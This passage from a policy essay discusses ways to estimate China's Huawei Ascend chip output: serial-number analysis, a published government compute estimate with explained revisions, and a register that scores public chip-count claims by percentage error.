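Serial numbers might help estimate chip production where auditors have no access. Radford and colleagues recall that statisticians in the Second World War used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production more accurately than intelligence analysts had. Analysts could try this with Ascend chips if Huawei numbers them in order, though Huawei could defeat the method by scrambling the numbers.

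**A published government estimate.** ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a credible estimate of China's compute to know whether its export controls work, and hopes the government has a secret one. An annual public estimate would be most useful if it gave a range for each supply route and explained any change from the year before. ODNI's standards already require intelligence analysts to explain changes in their judgements. Under a similar rule, Commerce would have had to explain how a ceiling of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 became "a few million" for 2026.

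The public version of an estimate can also mislead. A week before Congress was due to vote on using force in Iraq, the CIA released a public version of its intelligence estimate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that the intelligence community had misrepresented its own intelligence. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate was one reason Congress later required evaluations of analysts' work. But in its sourcing rules, ODNI still tells agencies to remove sourcing information from products meant for the public. Readers of a public compute estimate would therefore see its conclusions without the evidence most useful for checking them.

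The estimate could rely on public evidence where possible and give the adjustment based on secret evidence as a separate number. Intelligence agencies might still object that the adjustment reveals what they can see. The White House and BIS would also have reason to resist, because a fixed method makes it harder to find a figure that suits the next decision.

A university or think tank could keep a register of claims, recording the date, unit and exact quantity of each, and score them by percentage error when better evidence appears. If Huawei turned out to have shipped 800,000 chips in 2025, Nvidia's claim of one million would score +25%, and a claim of 200,000 deliveries would score −75%. With enough scores, analysts could correct for each source's measured bias instead of guessing at it.

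People already score sources informally. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had "really damaged their credibility on Capitol Hill" with claims that were hard to believe. But Allen supports the controls, and a register would let others check whether his side's numbers have been any more accurate.

Companies, consultants and campaigners who profit from striking numbers would have the most to lose from the register. They could avoid a bad score by giving vague figures such as "a few million", so the register should also record how often a speaker declines to give a testable figure. The register would take years to become useful, and it would cover smuggling badly because the true number may never be known.
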